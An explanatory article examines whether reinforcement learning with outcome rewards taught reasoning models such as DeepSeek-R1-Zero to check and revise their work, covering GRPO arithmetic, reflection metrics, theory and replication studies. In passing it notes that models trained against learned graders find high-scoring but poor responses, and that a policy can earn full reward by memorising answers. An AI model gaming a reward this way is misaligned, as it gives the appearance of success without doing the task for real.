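# Did reinforcement learning teach language models to check their own reasoning?

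## How outcome rewards train a reasoning model, and what counts as reflection

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In many traces the model seems to check itself. It writes "wait", goes back over a step, and sometimes discards it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that this behavior had become common in a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and a score determines which of them become more likely. DeepSeek had not first tuned the model on worked examples of self-checking. Partway through an algebra problem, one intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the problem over. The phrase became well known, and researchers have argued ever since about what the training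 taught the model.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program produces a response by sampling, which means drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Because each draw is random, a model asked the same question sixteen times can give sixteen different responses, some right and some wrong.

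A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text, before any tuning to answer questions or any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A base model can already have been exposed to reasoning in its training text. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the report published in *Nature*, describes the training text as web pages and e-books with a lot of mathematics and code, and reports that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

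A base model is trained to continue text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave mathematics questions without any surrounding text to several base models, and DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to attempt an answer. The usual remedy is a template, a fixed passage of text wrapped around each question. DeepSeek's template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks the problem through and then replies. It asks for the reasoning inside "think" tags and the answer inside "answer" tags, but it doesn't ask the model to check anything or try a second method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain that they kept the template this simple to see what the model would do without hints about content.

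### What earns the reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score had two equally weighted parts, an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward depended on the final result. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its answer in a set form, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a program ran the model's code against a set of tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that a correct solution scored 1 and anything else scored 0. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning inside the designated tags. The content of that reasoning affected the score only through the answer it led to.

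An outcome reward scores only the final result, not the steps. The alternative is to score each step. DeepSeek's researchers had tried both in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), using a second neural network as the grader. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they stopped using neural graders on reasoning problems because, in long training runs, a model tends to find responses that get high scores without being good. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the general name for training a model on its own sampled responses with an automatic check of the result.

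Before reinforcement learning, most developers had fine-tuned the model to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped this stage and applied RLVR directly to a base model, an approach known as zero RL. The company's reasons were that human solutions might limit the methods the model would try, and that they often leave out the checking. Zero RL also makes it easier to trace where reflection comes from, because without an imitation stage, any habit in the finished model came from either the original training text or the reinforcement learning.

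### One update, step by step

The algorithm that turned scores into changes in the model was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* had introduced. At each step of training DeepSeek took 32 questions and sampled 16 responses to each. Every response received its reward, and GRPO then compared it with the other fifteen responses to the same question by computing its advantage:

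advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that one response in the sixteen is correct, and that all sixteen have their tags in order. The format reward then adds the same amount to every score and disappears when the mean comes off, which leaves a single 1 and fifteen 0s. The mean is 1/16, or 0.0625. The standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16), about 0.242. So the correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.87, and each of the others has (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about −0.26. (Software that divides by n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives +3.75 and −0.25.)

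Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the general case. If a share p of the responses is correct, each correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect one has −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 1/2 these are +1 and −1. With 15 of 16 correct, the example is reversed, and each correct response gets +0.26 while the incorrect one gets −3.87. Rare correct responses to hard questions are therefore strongly reinforced, which matters if the first useful self-checks are also rare. When all sixteen responses are correct, or all are incorrect, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), whose recipe also drops the format reward, filters out such groups. A base model that never produces a correct answer to a question gets no signal from it, however long the training runs.

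Every token in a response gets the response's advantage. If the advantage is positive, the update changes the model's parameters to make each of those tokens more probable after the text that preceded it, and if it is negative, the update makes them less probable. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much at once.

So if the one correct response happens to contain the sentence "Wait, let me check that", every word of the sentence gets +3.87. So does every word of every pointless aside in the same response. Nothing in the calculation separates the step that solved the problem from the padding around it. What sorting there is comes from comparison across responses. Had the same aside appeared at the same point in all sixteen, it would have received one push of +3.87 and fifteen of −0.26, and these add up to zero. Roughly speaking, a phrase gains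 ground when it turns up more often in right responses than in wrong ones. That is a correlation, and a phrase can profit from it by merely keeping company with whatever did the work. (The balance is not perfect either: GRPO's usual formula also divides by the length of each response, which goes easier on wrong answers when they are long.)

The group average replaces the second network that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains to predict the eventual reward from a half-finished response. DeepSeek notes in its supplement that this prediction is difficult if the model may later, on reflection, contradict what it has written so far.

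GRPO also includes a KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty pulls the model back towards a reference model, a frozen copy of some earlier state. It equals x − ln x − 1, where x is the probability the reference model gives to a piece of text divided by the probability the current model gives to it. When the two models agree, x is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the current model's probability is double the reference model's, the penalty is about 0.19; if it is half, the penalty is about 0.31. A coefficient scales the penalty down before it counts against the reward.

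How much this penalty restrains a model depends on the settings, and DeepSeek's were loose. The coefficient was 0.001, against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and every 400 steps the latest version of the model became the new reference. The penalty therefore pulled the model towards a recent version of itself, and over 10,400 steps the model could move far from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Some researchers omit the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that it mainly keeps a model within the range of outputs that a learned grader can score accurately, and that a rule which checks the answer is not limited to such a range. Others keep the penalty. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes it in its statement of GRPO.

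### Reflection, verification and backtracking

Reflection is the umbrella term for passages in which a model re-examines what it has already written. It covers verification, which is checking a step or an answer already reached, and backtracking, which is abandoning a line of reasoning and taking another. Take an invented trace for the problem of finding two whole numbers with sum 20 and product 91:

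> I will try pairs that add up to 20. 1 × 19 = 19, 2 × 18 = 36, 3 × 17 = 51. This is slow, so let me try another approach. Write the numbers as 10 − d and 10 + d. Their product is 100 − d², which must equal 91, so d = 3 and the numbers are 7 and 13. Let me check: 7 + 13 = 20 and 7 × 13 = 91. The answer is 7 and 13.

The switch from listing pairs to algebra is backtracking, and the sums near the end are verification. The sums confirm an answer that was already right, so a trace without them would have earned the same reward. The same check would have been very useful if the algebra had gone wrong. Text that reads like reflection but does not improve the answer is superficial reflection, and it can look just like the useful kind.

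Researchers define reflection differently. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, separate verification from backtracking, and count backtracking only when the model has detected an error. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses "reflection" only for checking and labels backtracking separately. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does not count a remark that an answer seems reasonable, or that the model is unsure, unless the model actually checks or reconsiders something. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is stricter still and counts a step only if it refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning. If the words "Let me check" were removed from the invented trace, the sums that follow would probably fail that test, even though the arithmetic would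 be the same.

### Three ways of measuring it

The simplest method is to count revision markers, the words and phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" that often open a reflection. *ReflCtrl* (2025) splits each trace at its blank lines and searches the pieces for such phrases. The count depends on which words are on the list. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, three people each thought up reflective words, which were merged into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". "But" and "however" also occur in plenty of text that contains no reflection. Liu and colleagues chose fifteen much narrower terms, such as "recheck" and "think again", and unlike the DeepSeek list, theirs left out "wait" because it so often gave false hits.

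Even the narrow list counts some phrases that aren't reflection. One response that Liu and colleagues examined contained an instruction to increase a number "and check again", which describes a search procedure rather than a second thought. Counting markers also misses any check made without one. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model on a number puzzle and saw it move from commenting on its attempts to trying one combination after another, with no words of evaluation, until something worked. Raw totals also rise for almost any word when responses get longer. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, instead report markers per 1,000 tokens.

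Researchers can also give the trace to a second language model, along with written definitions, and have it label or count the reflections. This judge can catch checks that no keyword reveals. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), the judge is told to look for implicit as well as explicit verification. It must also say whether the behaviour contributed to a correct answer, though it can only form an opinion from reading the trace. A judge can also mistake ordinary working for reflection. Liu and colleagues' judge flagged a response that was looking for a multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500, rejected 496 and moved on to 492. They call this a false positive, which is debatable because a looser definition of backtracking might include it. They ended up checking the judge and the keyword list against each other. In Kou and colleagues' work, one judge's labels showed the opposite trend to the human labels.

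Human labels are the standard for testing the other two methods, but they are slow to collect, and a small sample can miss rare behaviour. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorts reasoning steps into seventeen categories and calls large-scale hand labelling prohibitively expensive. The human audit by Kou and colleagues that revealed the judge's errors covered 60 sentences. Ten annotators with doctoral-level training settled the labels by discussion. No two of them labelled the same sentences independently, so their rate of disagreement is unknown.

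### DeepSeek's claim and the questions inside it

Guo and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning with these rewards led DeepSeek-R1-Zero to develop reflection and verification without being explicitly taught how to reason. They present the model's sudden increase in use of the word "wait" during training, as its scores on competition mathematics rose, as a clear sign that it developed these behaviors on its own.

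The claim combines three questions. One is whether the model first learned reflection from its training text or reinforcement learning produced it. GRPO can only strengthen what the model samples, so some version of the behaviour has to appear before the reward can act on it. But a base model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sentence, so "already there" can describe anything from something the model does regularly to something it almost never does. It therefore matters how often the behaviour appeared before reinforcement learning.

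Why reflection becomes more frequent during training is a separate question. It may increase because it leads to correct answers, because it occurs alongside something else that does, or because responses are getting longer for other reasons. Another question is whether re-examining an answer ever corrects it. A model could inherit the habit of writing "wait", write it ten times as often after training, and still give the answer it would have given anyway. Its checks could also become better at catching errors without becoming more frequent, and a count of markers like "wait" would miss that improvement. Testing whether a check affects the answer requires comparing the answers before and after it, or removing the check and seeing whether the answer changes.

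## When an outcome reward favours checking and starting again

An outcome reward gives no credit for checking itself, but responses that contain a check will get a higher reward on average if the check leads the model to replace wrong answers more often than right ones.

### One check and one retry

Suppose a model's first answer to a question is right with probability p. The model then checks the answer, rejecting it with probability h if it is wrong and probability f if it is right. After a rejection, the model starts again, succeeds with probability p as before, and submits the new answer without checking it.

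The final answer can be right because the first one was right and passed the check, which has probability p(1 − f). It can also be right because the check rejected the first answer and the retry succeeded. A rejection has probability pf + (1 − p)h, so this route contributes p[pf + (1 − p)h]. Adding the two and subtracting p, the accuracy without any check, leaves

change in accuracy = p(1 − p)(h − f)

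With p = 0.4, h = 0.7 and f = 0.25, the change is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.108, or about 11 percentage points. In 100 questions, the model first gets 40 right and 60 wrong. The check rejects 10 of the right answers and 42 of the wrong ones, and about 21 of the 52 retries succeed. Adding the 30 right answers that passed the check gives about 51 right answers in total. On easier questions, with p = 0.9, the same check adds only 4 points because there are few wrong answers to catch. The gain also shrinks on very hard questions, where a retry rarely works.

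Whether checking helps depends on h − f. If the model rejects right and wrong answers equally often, it gains nothing from checking, no matter how often it writes "wait".

These numbers are illustrative, and the formula favours retrying because it assumes that the retry is independent of the first attempt. A model that misread the question once will probably misread it again. If the two attempts have the same success rate but a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by (1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.75 the 11 points become less than 3. The model may also repeat the misreading when it checks its answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which studies models that grade their own responses during training, lists the biases that the grader initially shares with the generator as one cause of failure.

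A similar balance applies when the prompt to reconsider comes from outside the model. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged the multiple-choice answers of four open models without giving a reason. This raised accuracy only when corrected wrong answers outnumbered abandoned right ones. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A tight length limit during training could therefore keep the reward from reflecting the value of checking.

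A model can also check each retry and continue until it accepts an answer. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as a series of attempts, each followed by a decision to stop or try again. In the notation above, its formula for final accuracy is p(1 − f) / [1 − pf − (1 − p)h], which gives 62.5% for the p = 0.4 example.

They estimated the three rates on multiplication problems, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions. After reinforcement learning, it rejected roughly 40–60% of its wrong answers and very few right ones, even on problems harder than those in training. On the hardest problems, which multiplied a three-digit number by a nine-digit one, its first attempts were correct less than 20% of the time. Putting p = 0.2, h = 0.5 and f = 0 into the formula gives 33%, and the model scored 34%. On the same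 problems, a version fine-tuned on traces with a lot of reflection rejected almost none of its wrong answers and scored 0%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the KL penalty. The advantage is the same throughout a response, but the penalty is summed over hundreds of tokens of working and has only one term for the decision to stop or retry. The decision is therefore freer to change. Their proof omits clipping and treats each decision as a single step. The penalty also can't explain much in runs where it is as weak as DeepSeek's, or absent.

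### When checking is easier than solving

For h to be well above f, the model must recognise right answers that it could not reliably produce. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, call this a verification-generation gap. The gap is large in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because finding the right combination is hard but testing it takes one line of arithmetic. On long multiplication, Llama-3.2-3B could do little to check its work.

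The researchers trained that model on both tasks. On Countdown its responses grew longer, and accuracy kept rising as they raised the token limit from 512 to 2,048. On multiplication accuracy levelled off, and 16 times as many tokens at test time added at most 2%. They then fine-tuned the original model on multiplication traces that contained checks, taken from a stronger reasoning model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time the model behaved on multiplication much as it had on Countdown. The traces may have taught it more than checking, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of checking.

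Setlur and colleagues' mathematical model assumes a perfect check (h = 1, f = 0) and independent attempts. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k, or about 8% for five attempts with p = 0.4. A language model that stops too early loses this benefit, but the researchers argue that the negative advantage on a wrong response makes stopping at that point less likely and shifts some of the probability to continuing, for instance with "Wait". When they removed the negative updates on Countdown, the number of attempts and response length both levelled off.

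Their theorem shows only that, for a policy whose memory holds just its last action, penalising a likely but wrong action tends to spread probability over the alternatives. It doesn't show that a language model will use the extra variety for checking.

### A habit too rare to see

GRPO trains a model only on responses sampled from it, and DeepSeek sampled 512 at each step. If a useful habit occurs in 1 response in 10,000, it will appear about once every 20 steps. A researcher who reads 1,000 responses from the base model has a 90% chance of missing it, and may conclude that training discovered the habit. Another researcher who searches 100,000 responses from the same model and finds about ten cases may conclude that the base model already had it.

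The habit also has to raise the chance of a correct answer. With the p = 0.4 figures above, about 26 of the 51 responses would be right, compared with 20 or 21 without the check. Luck could easily create or erase a difference that small, so training might strengthen the habit in one run and weaken it in another.

If the habit of checking and starting again does take hold, it can spread quickly. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models to report whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones (its parity). Some training examples showed the working and the rest gave only the answer. The models were always right when they wrote out the working, and guessed correctly half the time when they didn't. If each round of training then keeps only correct responses and fits the model to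 them, the odds of a worked response double every round, so worked responses that start at 1 in 10,000 make up more than half of all responses after 14 rounds.

The same reasoning applies to the check-and-retry example. At p = 0.4, checking raises accuracy from 40% to 50.8%, which multiplies the odds of checking by 1.27 each round. The probability of checking then passes one half after about 39 rounds. At p = 0.9, the multiplier is only 1.045, and this takes more than 200 rounds. Training on questions the model nearly always gets right would therefore do much less to encourage checking.

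The parity experiments also show how an audit can miss an ability. One model was trained on examples of which a quarter included working. When it always chose the most probable next token, it gave short answers and scored at chance, although a quarter of its random samples contained correct working. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 100%. The theorem behind this result covers simple linear predictors and a reward that checks the whole chain of working, but Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in transformers (the kind of network used for language models) with a reward for the answer alone. The working in these examples was ordinary calculation, with no reflection.

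Training can also settle on a worse strategy. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes how early updates favour options that the model has already found rewarding, while a better but rare option seldom gets sampled. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a case in which a wrong procedure gives the right answer half the time, and proves that a poor base model can get stuck using it. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives a more general limit. In its framework, a learner can access the pretrained model only by sampling, and the running time of any algorithm depends on coverage, which is roughly how much probability the model already gives to good responses. Poorly covered behaviour is therefore slow to find, perhaps too slow for training to find it in practice.

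### The best policy need not reflect

Standard reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to work out each answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Markovian* that a policy which never reflects can get the highest possible reward, for instance by memorising the answers to the training questions. Making and correcting a mistake takes more steps than going straight to the answer, so it brings no benefit when steps are limited or later rewards count for less. When steps are unlimited and later rewards count equally, a corrected mistake doesn't reduce the reward, and a reflective policy may do equally well.

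In a test of the idea, a model trained using GRPO with a limit of 32 tokens per response stopped reasoning and simply stated answers. It matched the training accuracy of a run with a 1,024-token limit but did badly on new questions. However, the theorem concerns the best possible policy, and a real training run may end far short of it. A model that sees each question only a few times may never memorise the answers.

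Zhang and colleagues propose a different objective, which rewards a model for keeping several candidate answers open and dropping those that the evidence rules out. In a toy task, a model had to write the prompt's token three times in a row, with the tokens 0 and 1 used for training and 2 for testing. The model trained with the standard objective memorised 000 and 111 and failed the test, while the one trained with the new objective learned to keep trying other triplets.

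They also prove that such an adaptive policy can do exponentially better on new problems. With four equally likely answers, a fixed policy is right a quarter of the time, while the adaptive one always finds the right answer. However, the proof lets the adaptive policy see the reward each time it reaches a candidate. A language model facing a new question has only its own check, with whatever h and f it has.

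Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, reach a similar conclusion about the best policy, but explain why thinking can appear during training. They add "thought actions", which change an agent's internal state but earn no reward and don't affect the outside world. An optimal policy never takes these actions, but a training update can favour one if the current policy does better after it.

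In their example, an agent in a corridor of ten cells walks away from the goal in one internal state and towards it in the other. After one update, the agent switches to the second state and then walks to the goal. After ten updates, it walks straight to the goal without switching. Thinking, which here means switching states, made up for a poor starting policy until training corrected the policy itself. This worked only because the agent could already walk towards the goal in its second state.

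Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet this condition by giving eleven of them addition problems with and without the partial sums written out. With the partial sums, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 0% to 48.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 5% to 96%. The researchers supplied the partial sums, so the test shows that these models benefit from good working, but not how often they would write it themselves. The theory also doesn't distinguish between working something out for the first time and going back over it.

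### Two proofs about training itself

Two proofs from 2026 concern how small transformers change during training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that sees the links of two chains in scrambled order, along with a starting point, and must name the end of the chain containing that point. The model can step forward, step back or jump to the other chain, and its reward depends only on its final answer. A model that wandered back and forth along the correct chain could still score almost perfectly, yet training makes backward steps rarer and leads the model to step forward every time. These backward steps are not responses to errors, so the result is only weak evidence about backtracking, but it does show that an outcome reward can favour the direct route when the model can learn one.

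The result depends on having enough easy examples that start near the end of a chain. Without them, the model barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the same obstacle on long problems, where the useful signal is hard to find among exponentially many possible responses. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations. It solved 96.2% of the hardest test problems after training on mixed difficulties, and 52.9% after training on the hardest alone. Their proof covers a one-layer linear transformer that starts with a slight preference for stepping forward. The proof also uses exact average updates instead of samples, which avoids the problem of sampling rare behaviour.

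Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, study something closer to true backtracking. Their agent explores a hidden tree and earns a reward only when it finds the goal at the end of a branch. They start every trainable parameter at zero and train on trees one level deep, then two. The agent learns to explore new branches and back out of dead ends, and this carries over to deeper trees. One part of the network keeps track of the branches tried, and another detects failure and makes the agent back up.

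So backtracking can emerge from an outcome reward without any demonstrations, but this setting makes it unusually easy. The environment labels every dead end, which amounts to a perfect check, and the only legal move from there is back up. With three branches at each fork, the untrained agent also chooses "up" a quarter of the time, so there are plenty of examples for the reward to reinforce. A language model has to detect the error itself, and where it might write "wait", it has tens of thousands of other tokens to choose from.

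## What was seen in training runs, from DeepSeek-R1-Zero to a trillion parameters

Researchers who think reinforcement learning produced reflection point to training runs in which reflection was rare at the start and common by the end. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example. Other groups have since trained base models with half a billion to a trillion parameters in similar ways, and some of their results are stronger evidence for DeepSeek's claim than its own results.

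### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek neither asked for reflection in its template nor rewarded it directly, yet the model improved greatly. The original January 2025 text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The revised text gives the final figure as 77.9%. Guo and colleagues also tracked accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%.

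Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the same run. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning to use more text on a problem, and developing reflection as it did so. The evidence that reflection developed is one quoted passage and two charts of word counts.

The passage comes from an intermediate version of the model, at a training step that DeepSeek doesn't specify. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root and squares again, which gives

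x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

DeepSeek then omits some of the text. After the gap, the model writes the "aha moment" line and goes back to the original equation. It squares both sides as before, and is about to square them a second time when the excerpt ends.

The original *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as the model learning to think longer about a problem by re-evaluating its first approach. The model does start again without anyone telling it to, but the algebra before the gap is correct and leads to the answer. Treating the equation as a quadratic in a gives a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x. Only the first fits the original equation when a is greater than 1, so the single solution is x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The model may have made a mistake in the part that DeepSeek left out, but a reader can't tell from the printed lines whether it had noticed an error or whether starting again helped.

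The word counts are better evidence because they cover the whole run. The combined count of the ten reflective words rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. By contrast, "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. Their chart's scale runs to 14,000 for all ten words and to 1,400 for "wait", so "wait" probably made up only about a tenth of the total even at its peaks. Most of the overall rise must have come from the other nine words, which include "but" and "however".

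These are raw counts, and the responses also grew longer during training. If the average response grew more than sevenfold, reflective words became less frequent per token. Guo and colleagues don't report a per-token rate.

### The change at step 8,200

A change in the training setup also makes the spike in "wait" harder to interpret. According to the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and response length jumped as a result. The January 2025 account of the run doesn't mention the change.

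A response that hits the limit before it reaches an answer earns no accuracy reward. Under the old limit, the longest attempts therefore failed, including any in which the model had checked its work at length. Once DeepSeek doubled the limit, some of those attempts could finish and earn a reward, and GRPO would then have reinforced every "wait" in them. Longer responses also contain more words of every kind. Either effect could have raised the count shortly after step 8,200, even if the model had become no better at noticing its mistakes.

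The new limit might explain most of the spike, but it can't explain the occasional uses of "wait" thousands of steps earlier, so something had already begun to change. Guo and colleagues describe the timing too coarsely to show whether the spike began just before or just after the limit changed, and DeepSeek doesn't report a second run with the old limit. The revised text still describes the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which is hard to reconcile with its account of step 8,200.

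### What peer review changed

DeepSeek's researchers made their descriptions less anthropomorphic and added technical detail in response to referees, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The January 2025 version said that reflection and the exploration of alternatives "arise spontaneously" and that reinforcement learning might unlock "new levels of intelligence in artificial systems". The revised *DeepSeek-R1* says that the model "increasingly exhibits" such strategies, and it replaces the new levels of intelligence with "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs". It still says that the model developed these strategies autonomously.

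The revised version also changes the meaning of "aha moment" from the algebra passage to the sudden increase in "wait", with the passage as an illustration. Other researchers can at least look for such an increase in their own runs, but the new length limit makes it the hardest part of DeepSeek's record to interpret.

Two of the referees have publicly discussed the work. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications suggest DeepSeek's recipe can produce strong reasoning performance without examples copied from OpenAI's models. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objected in Science News to the idea that a model trained only on outcomes has learned something about the process of reasoning. These views are compatible, because a recipe can reliably produce high scores even if the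 text before the answer is a poor guide to how the model got there.

### Ten base models, one recipe

Many of the early replications, among them Open-Reasoner-Zero and Logic-RL, used base models from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that these models are poor subjects for studying where self-checking and backtracking come from, because they already do both before any reinforcement learning. They also criticized the replications for tending to track accuracy, response length or keywords, and found that keywords correlate only weakly with actual reflection.

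They therefore ran zero RL on ten base models, including several from outside the Qwen family. Each model trained on about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems and earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. During training, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the models' responses to a separate set of olympiad problems. It looked for verification, backtracking, enumeration (working through the possible cases) and subgoal setting (breaking a problem into parts). Accuracy rose in all ten models, but the behaviours didn't. For eight of the models, the results were as follows, with accuracy averaged over six mathematics tests:

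| Base model | Accuracy before and after | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold from a low level |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold; verification also rose |
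| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% → 36.1% | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold; verification also rose |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Common from the start, with little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Common from the start, with little change |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% → 18.6% | Rare throughout |

Mistral-Small-24B is probably the best evidence in these reports that an outcome reward can make reflection common. The model is from outside the Qwen family, the reward ignored format, and GPT-4o judged what the responses did rather than counting words. In one example, the trained model substitutes its solution into the original expression and the solution fails, so it writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. Unlike DeepSeek's algebra passage, this example shows a check that led to a correction.

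The same model, Mistral-Small-24B, also became better at solving problems, not just more consistent. Its pass@1 after training was higher than its base model's pass@8, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training improved the model's underlying reasoning. The result doesn't establish that reflection caused the improvement, since the model may also have learned to make better first attempts.

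The bottom rows of the table suggest that reflection doesn't explain the gains in general. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B improved by about 15 points without reflecting noticeably more often. Their checks might have become more effective, which a frequency count wouldn't detect. That is very unlikely to explain the improvement in Mistral-7B-v0.1, which rarely reflected at any stage. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, still rose from 21.2% to 75.0%. Some of its responses grew longer, but Zeng and colleagues read them and found incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

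Two variations on these runs fit DeepSeek's account. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning, verification and backtracking didn't rise as high. DeepSeek had avoided fine-tuning partly because it expected human solutions to leave out such steps. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the easiest problems, its responses became shorter, though length is only an indirect sign of checking. A model that is nearly always right has few errors to catch, so checking adds little to its reward.

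### Mathematics, code and pictures

The kind of problem also matters. *SRPO* (Kuaishou's Kwaipilot team, 2025) applied zero RL to Qwen2.5-32B, the same model DeepSeek had used for a smaller counterpart of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Kuaishou's version scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's, after about a tenth as many training steps.

The team compared different training data before settling on a recipe. When trained on mathematics alone, the model wrote steadily longer responses and began to check steps and re-examine them. Training on code alone improved its coding scores, but it developed little explicit reasoning. In the team's published example, the model puts nothing between its "think" tags and goes straight to the program. A mixture of the two produced inconsistent results, with some reasoning on mathematics problems and short, direct answers to coding ones. The team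 therefore trained on mathematics first and added code later. In a comparison of the two approaches, this raised the AIME score from 40.5% to 44.3% and the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 35.1% to 38.7%.

Both kinds of training started from the same base model and scored only the result, so an outcome reward isn't enough by itself to make reflection grow. One possible reason for the difference is that checking is much less useful in code, because a model can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back, but to check a program it has to work out what the code would do. Another is that the base model had been trained on more mathematics with the working written out. *SRPO* doesn't test either explanation, and it gives examples of the differences in behaviour but doesn't measure them.

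Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, looked for the same effect in a model that takes images as well as text. They made VisualThinker-R1-Zero by training Qwen2-VL-2B, a base model with two billion parameters, on questions about computer-generated scenes, such as where one object is relative to another. Accuracy rose from 31.38% to 59.47% on CV-Bench, a test with 2,638 questions of this kind about real images. Responses first got shorter, because training soon stopped the model from writing HTML code as the base model had done, and then got longer.

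Zhou and colleagues support their claim of an "aha moment" with a single quotation. After concluding that a bed is not above a doorway, the model writes "But wait! I can think of something else." They don't count such remarks or show whether the second thought improved the answer. Much of the gain in accuracy may also be unrelated to reasoning. The depth questions ask which of two objects is closer, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time. The base model scored 0.16%, presumably because it failed to give usable answers. After training it scored 54.16%, little better than guessing.

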